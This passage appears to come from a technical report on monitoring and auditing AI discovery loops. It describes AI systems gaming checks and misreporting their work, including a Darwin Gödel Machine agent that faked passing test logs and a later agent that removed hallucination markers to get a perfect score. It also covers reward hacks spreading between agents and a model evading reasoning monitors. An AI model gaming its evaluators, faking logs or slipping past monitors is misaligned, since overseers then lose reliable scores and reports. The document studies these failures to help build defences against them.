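The flag rates are less certain than the giant scores because nobody compared the flags with human labels. The second model may have flagged candidates that contained no exploit and missed small exploits in others.

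The monitor read about 376 of the weaker model's candidates over four runs and flagged none. A monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of honest code would have flagged about 19, so the actual false-alarm rate on this model's code is probably below 1%. If the rate is similar for the stronger model's code, most of the flags there were correct. It could be higher, though, since a stronger model's honest code may be more elaborate and harder for the monitor, a small model, to follow.

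### Did the monitor improve the search?

Monitored runs never did better than unmonitored ones in Ishibashi and colleagues' table, although the researchers write that detection improved the stronger model's results. With the stronger model, both kinds of run reached 2.63599 without access to past trials, and the monitored runs did worse with access. With the weaker model, the monitored runs did worse in both comparisons.

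The text and the table also differ on how many candidates were flagged. The text gives 29 of 352 (8.2%), while the table gives 26 of 338 (7.8%) for what seems to be the same condition. The table averages two runs, so the text may describe only one of them, which would roughly fit the numbers.

The losses are weak evidence against the monitor because, with only two runs per condition, they could easily be due to chance. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute the weaker model's losses to the tokens that the monitor used, which left fewer for new candidates. But the monitored runs produced only 3 to 8% fewer candidates than the others, so chance probably played a part too.

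With the stronger model, the monitored runs produced about a quarter fewer candidates. In the runs without past trials, each candidate used about 119,000 tokens with the monitor and 90,000 without it. If the monitor accounts for the whole difference, it used about 29,000 tokens per candidate. At the average prices in the paper, those tokens cost 3 cents, compared with 88 cents for the proposer's work. The experiment fixed the number of tokens rather than the amount of money, so the drop in candidates overstates the monitor's cost.

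More surprisingly, scores above ten billion did not ruin the unmonitored searches. There are two likely reasons. The task may have been too easy for the stronger model, which matched AlphaEvolve's result after about 3.9 million tokens, a tenth of the budget. The best packing may also have entered the archive before the first giant score appeared.

The selection rule also limits the damage. Vesper picks a parent from the top fifth of an island 70% of the time, and from the rest 30% of the time. Only the ranking matters, so a false score of ten billion makes a program no more likely to be picked than a false score of 2.7. Under the Infinity Machine's rule, which uses the scores themselves, a program with a giant score would have been the parent nearly every time.

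Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3 only when they reported the results. Nobody has run the useful comparison, which would be between a loop that applies this rule before storage and one that also has a monitor. Circle packing is also a poor test of what a monitor adds, because its scores have a known upper limit. Most tasks have no upper limit that a line of code can check.

### Monitors for a benchmark, a kernel search and a training run

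Shetty and Jain (2025) built a monitor called HackDetector for GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software projects. A patch succeeds if the software still works and the patch achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up. HackDetector gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short rubric on what counts as gaming. GPT-5 judges the patch several times independently, and the majority verdict is used.

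One GSO task involves picking rows from a data set by number, which is much faster if the numbers are consecutive. To check whether they were, a model's patch looked only at the first, middle and last numbers in the list. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 has the same first, middle and last numbers as 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, so the patch returns row 3 instead of row 7. The tests contained no list like this one, but the shortcut is visible in the code.

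HackDetector flagged 30% of attempts on average. Overall, 18% of attempts passed the correctness tests but were still flagged, and this rate was up to 30% for models such as OpenAI's o3. Under the benchmark's strict speed requirement, the rate fell to 1–5%, which suggests that most exploits were too crude to match an expert's speed-up.

Shetty and Jain tuned HackDetector by checking hundreds of its detections by hand, but they don't give an error rate. Checking detections reveals false alarms but not the exploits that the monitor missed. HackDetector can also compare each patch with an expert's solution, whereas a discovery loop that is looking for a new result has no such solution to give its monitor.

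Majority voting over repeated readings helps with some errors. If a model randomly misses a given exploit 20% of the time, the majority of five readings misses it only about 6% of the time. If the model misses that exploit every time because it doesn't understand the trick, five readings are no better than one.

After the AI CUDA Engineer, Sakana AI used monitors to screen kernels before they reached the GPU. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that writes eight kernels per turn. Three monitors read each kernel, one for compilation errors, one for memory errors and one for numerical errors. The four kernels with the most favorable votes go on to the GPU, where compiling each one takes at least a minute.

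| Monitor | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Compilation | 82% |
| Memory access | 80% |
| Numerical correctness | 73% |

Random guessing would score 50%, because half the kernels in each test set were correct. Each set contained only 30 kernels, so the figures could easily be off by 15 points. They may also be too high, since the researchers used the same sets to tune the monitors' prompts, though the prompts still worked on about 20 other kernels.

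With the monitors on, the share of valid kernels rose from 55–70% to 80–85% on forward passes, the calculations that produce a network's output. Most of the gain came from filtering out compilation errors. A miss does little harm in this design, because the GPU test that follows will usually catch the faulty kernel.

These monitors judge whether a kernel is correct, not whether it cheats. Lange and colleagues dealt with cheating mainly by improving the tasks and tests. On 200 of the original KernelBench tasks, their system's average speed-up was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks with loopholes.

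*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a monitor that checks programs for cheating before they run. The developers used it during the reinforcement-learning training of a model that later serves as the proposer in an evolutionary search. On hard machine-learning tasks, early versions of the model shuffled the rows of the sample submission, a file that only shows the required format, and handed it in as a solution. The monitor was another model, o3-mini, which read each program. If it detected reward hacking, the program never ran and received a reward of −0.5.

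They report no accuracy for this judge. Their design also makes the accuracy hard to measure afterwards, because a program that never runs has no score to compare with the verdict. A false alarm does more harm in training than in a search, because besides discarding the program, it trains the model away from whatever legitimate method the program used.

### How well monitors agree with people

The best measured result comes from *EvilGenie* (2025), a reward-hacking benchmark built on contest programming problems, which are an easy setting because the programs are short and the goals are clear. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 as a judge gave one false alarm and, as far as the researchers know, missed nothing. On a problem with an incorrect test case, many judges made mistakes. The researchers expect larger codebases to be harder, and they cite earlier work in which judges did substantially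 worse on SWE-bench than on contest problems.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) used harder material, machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs. The researchers then collected human labels for 31 runs, most of them difficult, and set aside the unclear ones. Each judge matched the human label on 19 of the remaining 25.

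These cases are harder than average, so 76% is not the judges' overall accuracy. It is more useful for a builder to know that two judges can agree and both be wrong. The judges gave the same verdict on 23 of the labeled cases, and the human disagreed with them on five of those.

KernelBench-Verified has examples of such shared mistakes. Besides the four exploits that a manual review upheld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both flagged the same two legitimate kernels. These kernels had loops of a fixed length, 64 in one and 128 in the other, which matched the dimensions in the task. CUDA engineers routinely fix loop lengths to make kernels faster. The models flagged the kernels because they were judging whether the code would work for any input, which the benchmark doesn't require.

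One of the four upheld cases is debatable as well. The kernel multiplies a long row of numbers and records the running product at each step. Once the product has shrunk to exactly zero, the kernel stops, because the remaining entries already hold zeros. Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected that this gives wrong answers for larger inputs. But larger inputs would keep the product from reaching zero, so the kernel would keep multiplying, and a product that has reached zero stays there whatever ordinary number comes next. GPT-5.5 made the better objection that a later infinity or undefined value should change the result. The speed-up depends heavily on the test inputs, but the answers are right in almost any practical case.

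A builder therefore has to decide what counts as cheating before asking a model to detect it. For kernels, the instructions should state which input properties a candidate may rely on, such as dimensions, and which it may not, such as all values being positive.

### What a 90% catch rate means in a loop

Suppose a loop produces 1,000 candidates, of which 80 are exploits, and the monitor catches 90% of the exploits but wrongly flags 5% of the other 920 candidates. It catches 72 exploits, misses 8 and raises 46 false alarms, so 61% of its 118 flags are correct.

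The share of flags that are correct depends on how common exploits are. With only 10 exploits among the 1,000 candidates, the same monitor would catch 9 and raise about 50 false alarms, so roughly 85% of its flags would be wrong. A builder who sees mostly false alarms may conclude that the monitor is useless, when the proposer is just producing fewer exploits.

False alarms are usually the smaller problem. Losing 46 of 920 honest candidates is like shortening the search by 5%, if the monitor isn't more likely to flag the best ones. It might be, because a real breakthrough often has unusual code and a surprising score. Setting flagged candidates aside is therefore safer than deleting them.

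With eight misses, the monitor cuts the share of exploits from 8% of the candidates it reads to 0.9% of those that pass. But an exploit with a high score can become a parent repeatedly. If the errors are independent, a monitor that catches each exploit with 90% probability has about a 0.02% chance of catching all 80. Even at 99%, it would miss at least one more than half the time.

A second monitor can reduce either kind of error. The figures below hold if the two monitors are equally accurate and make mistakes independently.

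| Rule | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One monitor | 72 | 8 | 46 |
| Two monitors, reject if both flag | 65 | 15 | 2 |
| Two monitors, reject if either flags | 79 | 1 | 90 |

For most loops, it is better to reject a candidate if either monitor flags it, because one missed exploit can waste more turns than 90 false alarms. The real benefit will be smaller than the table shows. Results from *BAITBENCH* and KernelBench-Verified suggest that two models often make the same mistakes.

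### When the search works against its own judge

Dharna and colleagues collected two cases in which a search guided by a model's verdicts came to exploit them. A monitor that reads code could fail in the same ways, although neither of these models was meant to detect cheating.

The first is ACES, a system that generates Python puzzles. One model writes a puzzle and its solution for a chosen set of skills, such as recursion or string manipulation. A second model reads the code and labels the skills the puzzle requires, and ACES files the puzzle in its archive under those skills. The aim is to fill the archive with puzzles for every combination of skills.

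In an experiment that started with only three puzzles, the generator began adding a comment at the top of its code listing the skills the puzzle supposedly needed. The code below was often simple and unrelated to those skills. The labeling model repeated the list instead of working out the skills from the code, so most of the archive filled up and the system appeared to be producing a wide variety of sophisticated puzzles.

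The developers fixed this by giving the labeling model only the Python solution, without the generator's comments. A discovery loop can likewise remove comments and the proposer's explanations before the monitor reads a candidate. However, removing good comments makes honest code harder for the monitor to understand. Function and variable names can also mislead a monitor, and they are harder to remove.

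The second case is Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A scoring model estimated the probability that each answer was unsafe, and the search kept the prompts with the highest estimates in an archive. Some of these prompts did produce unsafe answers. Others were so unusual that the scoring model mistook safe answers for unsafe ones, and these ineffective prompts filled the archive.

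The developers replaced the score with a judge that compares answers. The judge proved harder to exploit, probably because a comparison doesn't produce an open-ended number for the search to push up. A monitor that can only reject candidates has some of the same protection. Its approval adds nothing to the score, so a candidate gains nothing from looking especially legitimate. But the search can still learn by trial and error to get candidates past the monitor.

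### Why selection favors what the monitor misses

This can happen even if the proposer isn't trying to deceive the monitor, as long as candidates vary, the monitor removes some kinds of exploit more reliably than others, and the loop generates new candidates from the survivors.

Suppose the 80 exploits are of two kinds, 40 of each. The monitor catches 95% of the first kind and 20% of the second, so 2 of the first kind and 32 of the second get through. Overall, it catches 46 of the 80, or 58%.

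If the next exploits are all children of the survivors and inherit their parents' method, 94% of them will be of the second kind, and the same monitor will catch about 24% of the total. Its catch rate will have fallen by more than half in one generation, although neither the monitor nor the proposer has changed.

A monitor's accuracy on a fixed set of examples can be a poor guide to its accuracy late in a search. The pattern of its errors also matters. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that, in reinforcement-learning experiments, realistic monitors suppressed reward hacking less well than simulated monitors that were similarly accurate but made random errors.

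Feedback to the proposer can speed up the decline, as it does with a hidden test. An agent that can run the monitor itself, as some can run the evaluator, could try many versions of its code in a single turn.

Upgrading the proposer without upgrading the monitor makes the problem worse. Vesper's cheap monitor kept out giant scores, but a small model may not understand a subtler exploit written by a stronger one. Newer models may also be harder to monitor in other ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does.

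A builder can track the decline by running hidden tests on candidates that the monitor has passed, starting with the highest scorers, where missed exploits are most likely. A random sample would often contain none. In the example with eight misses among 882 passed candidates, a sample of 50 has about a 37% chance of including at least one.

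## What does an archive of every version reveal?

A missed exploit may be discovered many turns after it entered the archive. The builder then has to trace where it began and which later candidates built on it. This is possible only if the harness has kept every version, with enough information to explain how each was produced.

### What the record has to contain

Every discovery loop stores programs and scores, because it needs them to choose parents. An audit needs more.

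| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
| --- | --- |
| Parents, and any other candidates in the prompt | Which candidates may have inherited an exploit |
| Diff from the parent | Which change introduced the exploit |
| Prompt | Whether the instructions forbade it, allowed it or suggested it |
| Configuration, such as the model, time limit and random seed | How to repeat the run |
| Evaluator version | Which scores a bug affected |
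| Scores and the evaluator's raw output | What the score should have been |
| Tool calls, with times | What the proposer did before it submitted the candidate |

The evaluator's version is easy to leave out of an archive, but without it, nobody can tell which scores came from faulty code after the evaluator is repaired. *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (2025) proposes tying every result to the exact versions of the evaluator, tools and harness that produced it.

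The Infinity Machine stores its evaluator's raw output and recalculates the score whenever it reads an archive entry. If the operator corrects the scoring range, old candidates get the right score without another run. Ganesan added this because one evaluation of a chip design takes 10 to 12 minutes.

A search archive often omits versions an auditor would want to see. In the KV-cache loop, each program belongs to a cell based on its length and how much it differs from other programs. According to Poudel and colleagues, a new program replaces the occupant of its cell if it scores strictly higher, so an exploit can replace a legitimate program. The researchers could return to the program from iteration 1,073 only because a copy had survived. The Darwin Gödel Machine discards agents that can't produce children, but an auditor may still want to see what they tried.

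The safest arrangement is a separate append-only log that the harness writes during the run. Three of Ganesan's proposer runs are missing from the records because the host or the controlling shell stopped before the harness had scored them.

### Why the proposer can't keep the record

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's own account of the project, describes an agent that faked a log showing its unit tests passing, although it had never run them. The log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later took it as proof that its changes worked. An auditor who had only the log would have been misled too. An example of a fake log in the research paper lists six tests, all passing, in a thousandth of a second.

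*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a record an agent could write itself is not evidence about the agent. The paper's research assistant keeps a log by watching the agent's actions. Each line gives the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and hashes of the files the action read or changed. The Infinity Machine's fixed core also records tool calls itself instead of relying on the agent's report.

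The log's location also affects whether the agent can change it. The agent in K-Dense BYOK has no tool for writing to the log, but the log is in the project folder and the agent runs commands with the user's own permissions, so an ordinary command could presumably change it. A discovery loop running in a container can avoid this by sending each entry to the host, where code in the container can't reach it.

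Builders can also chain the entries, so that each one includes a hash of the one before. Changing an old entry then breaks every later link. But someone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate the chain, so the builder should keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else. Hashes can show that a record is unchanged, but as *AgentEvolver* (2026) points out, they don't show that its claims are correct.

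Even a log that the agent can't alter has gaps. It may show that the agent ran a script but not what the script did. Brueckner and colleagues' software compares the folder before and after each command, and labels the link between a command and a file as inferred when it can't confirm which command changed the file. The software doesn't yet record library versions or random seeds, so an auditor may be unable to repeat a run.

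The agent's own notes are still worth keeping, because a written admission of an exploit is good evidence, though the absence of one proves little. In two of Ganesan's four cases of reward hacking, the proposers had described the exploit in writing before the operator found it in the scores. In a task to build the smallest possible neural network that adds ten-digit numbers, proposers got the count down to a single parameter by turning four others into constants in the code, and they mentioned this when asked about risks for reviewers. In a search for planets, a proposer noted that the scorer did not cap certain weak types of signal, then submitted 279 of them.

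### The agent that removed the markers

Because of the faked test logs, Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, gave the loop a new goal of evolving an agent that doesn't hallucinate tool use. An agent hallucinates tool use when it writes out an imaginary command and its result as plain text. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to do this when its context became very long.

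They ran the loop for 150 iterations and tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent could earn up to one point per task for having no hallucinated tool use in its log. It could earn a second point for using tools in every call to the model, but only after earning the first. The final score, from 0 to 2, was the average over the three tasks.

To detect hallucinations, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever it made a real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's plain text, the model was imitating a tool call. The agents had explicit instructions not to change the markers.

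Node 96, the second-best agent, scored 1.67, or five of the six available points. Agents in its lineage first improved the logging, then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool use from the text. Zhang and colleagues count this as honest progress. Deleting invented tool use is close to gaming the detector, because it also removes what the detector looks for, but it does keep the agent from believing a made-up result.

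Node 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. The second removed the markers, so the model had none to copy and the detector found none in its text, but the hallucinations continued.

The diff is short and looks harmless. It replaces the marked entries with a structured record of the same information, namely the tool's name, input and result. A comment in the code explains that the new format replaces the text markers. A reviewer who didn't know about the detector might well have approved the change as a tidy-up. The diff doesn't show whether the model changed the format to defeat the check or just to make it neater.

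Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. They report that this kind of hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible, but give no rates. Hiding the functions wasn't enough, because the code that wrote the markers was in the agent's main file, which the agent was supposed to edit. A harness that forwards the model's calls wouldn't need markers, because it would receive every reply and could check directly whether it contained a real tool request.

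The archive clearly helped to explain the exploit. It held the diff, the score and the two-step lineage, so the researchers could identify the exact change that removed the markers. Sakana AI also says the team could detect the exploit because the lineage was traceable. The paper supports this less clearly, since Zhang and colleagues write that they observed the hacking but don't say what made them look. A perfect score after two changes would have given them enough reason to check.

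On this evidence, the archive let people trace an exploit after it had worked, but there is no sign that it alerted anyone to the exploit. If the loop had automatically returned its highest-scoring node, the user would have received node 114 instead of node 96.

### Cleaning up a small tree

Once someone has traced an exploit, the archive can show which other candidates need checking. Suppose a buggy circle-packing evaluator checks each circle for overlap only with the next one in the list. Candidate D lets other pairs of circles overlap and scores 2.70. This is below the theoretical limit of 2.88, so nobody notices the exploit until the archive holds nine candidates.

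| Candidate | Parent | Old score | Score after repair | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | None (seed) | 2.20 | 2.20 | Stays |
| B | A | 2.41 | 2.41 | Stays |
| C | A | 2.35 | 2.35 | Stays |
| D | B | 2.70 | Invalid | Rejected |
| E | D | 2.72 | Invalid | Rejected |
| F | D | 2.52 | 2.52 | Restored from quarantine |
| G | F | 2.57 | 2.57 | Restored from quarantine |
| H | C, with E's code in the prompt | 2.71 | Invalid | Rejected |
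| I | C | 2.68 | Invalid | Rejected |

The clean-up has five steps.

1. Flag D, so that the loop can't choose it as a parent or put it in a prompt.
2. Quarantine everything that may derive from D. E, F and G are its descendants. H is not, but its proposer had seen E's code. A record of parents alone would miss this connection.
3. Repair the evaluator so that it compares all 325 pairs of circles instead of 25, and give it a new version number.
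4. Score the whole archive again. This exposes I, whose proposer found the same loophole independently. If the harness has stored each candidate's coordinates, it can check them without running any of the programs.
5. Restore the quarantined candidates that pass. F's proposer replaced the overlapping arrangement with a valid one, and G improved on it.

The best candidate is now G, with 2.57. Deleting D's branch would have been simpler, but it would have discarded G. F and G still need a closer look before they become parents, because they may have inherited another exploit that the repair doesn't cover. Comparing F with B, its last clean ancestor, shows everything that changed between them, including the changes made in D.

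The selection statistics also need correcting. The Infinity Machine divides a candidate's weight by one plus its number of children, so two cheating children cut C's weight to a third. The system also rewards search strategies whose candidates beat their parents. In eight of the 39 runs that beat their parents, some or all of the gain came from flaws in scorers that Ganesan later fixed. Unless the harness recalculates these rewards, it will keep favoring the strategies that found exploits.

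Rescoring takes much longer for a loop that evolves agents. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench takes about two weeks. An auditor can find where an exploit began by testing the agent in the middle of a lineage, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A lineage of 64 changes needs only six tests, as long as every agent after that change kept the exploit.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds that work on record-keeping for agents mostly concerns static logging, although deletion and rollback require a record of what was derived from what. *NovaFabric* (2026) is an exception because its tamper-evident records support "blast-radius" queries, which look for everything that one bad item affected.

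### When proposers can read the archive

In some loops, the proposers also use the archive. Vesper's agents can query a database of past trials, including code changes, scores and ideas for improvement. Ishibashi and colleagues suggest that an agent might look up which changes raised scores quickly on other islands. An exploit would appear near the top of those results, because exploits can raise scores quickly.

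With the stronger proposer, Vesper's code-reading monitor flagged 16.6% of candidates when agents could read past trials and 7.8% when they couldn't. This fits the idea that exploits spread through the archive, but each figure is an average of two runs, and the paper doesn't report the runs separately. One run with access could account for the whole difference, since rates of 7.8% and 25.4% average 16.6%. Even if both runs with access had higher rates than both runs without it, chance alone would produce that ordering one time in six.

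Having hundreds of candidates in each run doesn't solve this problem, because candidates in the same run share ancestors. One exploit found early can account for dozens of flags. The paper also leaves unclear whether agents could still read candidates that the monitor had flagged.

Larger experiments outside discovery loops support the same concern. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade using tricks to pass it. Some agents could open a shared file that contained their teammates' code and showed whether each submission was accepted or rejected.

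When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%.

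These rates would probably be lower in most discovery loops, where an honest candidate can also succeed. They also vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, cheated in 85% of its submissions after seeing ten passing programs from an agent trained to cheat. GPT-5.5 cheated in less than 1%, but its rate rose to about 25% on tasks where its first attempt failed and it got feedback.

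Hu and colleagues also derive a condition for when an exploit spreads. Suppose agents learn from k randomly chosen programs that passed the evaluator, and a small share x of all passing programs are exploits. An agent sees one exploit with a probability of about kx. If it copies that exploit with probability θ, then about kxθ of new attempts are successful exploits. If honest attempts pass at rate u, the share of exploits among the new passing programs is about kxθ/u. Each round therefore multiplies the share by

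R = kθ/u.

The exploit spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five examples, a 4% chance of copying and an honest success rate of 50%, R is 0.4. If the task is harder and only 10% of honest attempts pass, R is 2. R rises because there are fewer honest successes to dilute the exploits, even though the chance of copying stays the same. Discovery loops usually work on hard problems. They also favor high scorers instead of choosing at random, which makes exploits spread even faster.

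In some of Hu and colleagues' experiments on hard tasks, an exploit became more common after the agent that introduced it had left. The code comments defending it also became more frequent and more persuasive.

A discovery loop should therefore hide quarantined candidates from the proposers, not just label them as cheating. Vaid didn't test hiding them, so the benefit is still an inference. The host can keep the full record for auditors. The Infinity Machine gives its proposers only the parent solution and a summary of the archive with public scores. These proposers can't learn from the details of past failures, but in Vesper, access to past trials brought no clear improvement.

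### More than anyone can read

A complete archive can be too large for a person to review. Vesper's stronger proposer produced hundreds of candidates per run. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes fewer versions, but the changes can be large. One agent added about 340 lines of code and tests to get a more precise editing tool, and another pursued a similar goal with about 95 lines. At an average of 200 lines per change, a run of 80 agents would produce 16,000 lines of diffs, while the change that removed the markers took up only a few lines.

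The code may also become harder to understand as the loop runs. Van Stein, Kononova and colleagues (2025) found in *Code Evolution Graphs* that language models tend to write more complex code when a loop prompts them repeatedly, and that the added complexity sometimes hurts performance. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce agents whose internal logic people can't interpret. They don't measure whether this happened in their runs. If it did, the archive would still show what changed at each step, but a reviewer might not be able to tell what the change did.

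Comparing an agent's behavior with and without a self-modification may work better than reading its code. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a design that can replay a run up to the point of the modification, continue it both ways, and compare the results. The paper proposes this for self-improving agents but does not test it on one.

Simple searches can also narrow down what people need to read. A harness can list the candidates that beat their parents by an unusual margin, or whose diffs change code that a check depends on. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) uses search records to find lines that a loop deleted and later restored. The same method could show whether an exploit has returned after a clean-up. In the hallucination experiment, the researchers already knew that their detector depended on the markers, so searching the diffs for the markers' names would have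 led them straight to node 114.

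## Where does human approval help?

People who search an archive for exploits usually find them after the exploits have already worked. An approval gate involves a person earlier, because the loop can't continue, or its results can't be released, until that person responds. Papers use "human oversight" for several arrangements, including some in which neither step has to wait for a person.

### Four kinds of human checkpoint

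| Checkpoint | What the person examines | What waits for an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watching a run | Scores, logs and some of the code while the loop runs | Nothing |
| Approving each step | Every candidate | The loop, on every turn |
| Approving the evaluator | The scoring code, tests and limits | The start of the search |
| Reviewing results before release | The few candidates that somebody wants to publish or use | Publication or use |

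The Darwin Gödel Machine paper shows how loosely researchers use the term "human oversight". Its abstract lists human oversight among the safety precautions, but an appendix states that the loop evaluates self-modifications "without any human intervention". Both can be true, because Zhang and colleagues monitored the agents' performance and code changes while the loop ran by itself. They also chose not to deploy the agents in real development environments, which limited the harm an agent could do. But no agent needed a person's approval to enter the archive or become a parent.

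Human monitoring works only if people look at more than the score. Dharna and colleagues describe an early experiment in which agents learned to fight battles in the computer game StarCraft II. Rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going well. When they looked at the agents' behavior, they saw that the agents were running out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought for them.

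In another case, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack reached a character called the Oracle in 40% of attempts, far more often than the researchers expected. Recordings showed that it never went down to the Oracle's level. Instead, it ate a monster that causes hallucinations, then waited until another monster looked like the Oracle. Neither system was a discovery loop driven by a language model, but the same thing can happen in one. Someone watching a loop needs to inspect some of the candidates, starting with those that caused sudden jumps in the score.

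### How long review takes

Requiring human approval for every step is the strictest arrangement, but it is impractical in a large search. At five minutes per candidate, one person would need 125 hours, or more than three working weeks, to review a 1,500-candidate run like those in the KV-cache experiment. The researchers allowed each run at most a week of computing, so the loop would spend most of its time waiting for approval.

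Slower loops are different.

| Loop | Candidates | Review at five minutes each | Length of the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KV-cache search | 1,500 | 125 hours | Up to a week |
| Infinity Machine, fourteen problems | 104 | 8.7 hours | Six days |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 | 6.7 hours | About two weeks |

One person could approve all 80 agents in a two-week run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. At five minutes per agent, this would take about half an hour a day. Five minutes is too short to review a change of 340 lines, but even half an hour per agent would total only 40 hours. It is less clear how much the reviewer would catch, since the change that removed the markers used to detect hallucinations looked like a harmless tidy-up.

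For a large search, it makes more sense to check the evaluator and the best results than to review the whole run. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer can spend four hours on the evaluator and 24 minutes on each of the top ten candidates, nearly five times as much time as each would get in a review of the whole run.

Human review is probably most valuable when spent on the evaluator, because every candidate in the run can exploit a loophole in it. A reviewer can think of a program that would score well while doing as little of the task as possible, then write and run it. In the KV-cache search, that program keeps every token, and in a kernel task whose answer is always zero, it returns zeros. Capable researchers missed both loopholes at first, although these tests are easy to think of in hindsight, so it helps if the reviewer is not the person who wrote the evaluator.

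The ten best candidates may all descend from one exploit, so a reviewer should choose candidates from different lineages where possible and expect to go further down the list if the top-ranked one fails.

A loop can also stop whenever a candidate takes the lead. If the scores had no trend, the nth candidate would have a 1/n chance of being the best so far, so the expected number of leaders among 1,500 candidates would be

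1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,500 ≈ 7.9.

An improving search has more leaders than this, but reviewing even 50 takes only about four hours. In the KV-cache run, such a gate would have stopped the loop when the program that kept every token took the lead, and a reviewer who recognized the problem could have saved the rest of the run. The gate doesn't catch an exploit that scores slightly below the leader, and that exploit can still become a parent.

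### Automation bias

These calculations assume that people catch the problems in what they review. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) treats it as a risk to human autonomy and describes early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages it.

One of the studies behind that assessment is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some participants had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors such as age did, and people who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably.

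The size of the effect may be different in a discovery loop, because reading code differs from labelling data and an engineer reviewing a kernel knows more about the task than most survey participants know about theirs. But many approval gates, like the experiment, make rejecting more work than approving. Approval takes one click, while rejection means writing an explanation and perhaps arguing with a colleague. A builder can reverse this by letting a reviewer quarantine a candidate with one click and requiring a written reason for approval.

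Reviewers may also stop paying attention if they almost never find anything. The builder can test for this by planting known exploits in the review queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer who approves six out of ten doesn't provide much protection.

### Release review at Google and Sakana AI

Google has used AlphaEvolve's results in its infrastructure, where a false score could cause damage. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the checks on three of these results.

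The loop wrote a short function that helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues tested it in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used. After deployment, measurements across the data centres matched the simulator's results, and the function recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The team had preferred evolved code to a neural network partly because engineers can read and debug it, which makes human review much easier.

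AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. In a third case, AlphaEvolve optimized GPU code for a language-model operation called attention. Tests on random inputs checked candidates during the search, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs. Sakana AI's published GPU kernels would have benefited from a similar review.

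Novikov and colleagues don't report how many proposals the reviewers rejected or whether any contained an exploit. These are good examples of where to put a release gate, but they don't show how well the reviewers detect cheating.

Sakana AI and its university partners took a different approach with papers by the AI Scientist-v2, the successor to the AI Scientist. They chose three papers from a larger number the system had generated and submitted them to an ICLR workshop, with the agreement of the conference's leaders and the workshop's organizers (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, *The AI Scientist-v2*, 2025). Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

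Only one of the three papers scored high enough for acceptance, with an average of 6.33. The team withdrew it, as arranged with the organizers beforehand, because the research community had not yet settled how to treat papers written by AI. Automation bias can't weaken a rule that every accepted paper be withdrawn, since nobody has to judge whether the paper is good. But the rule blocks correct and faulty papers alike, so it provides no evidence that peer review catches exploits.

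### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI released results on a much larger scale on October 6, 2026, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two inherited the error through a construction that depended on it, much as a candidate's descendants inherit an exploit.

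Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and used one fixed procedure for most of the results. This may not have been a discovery loop, but loops raise the same question of who checks hundreds of results that a machine has produced with little effort.

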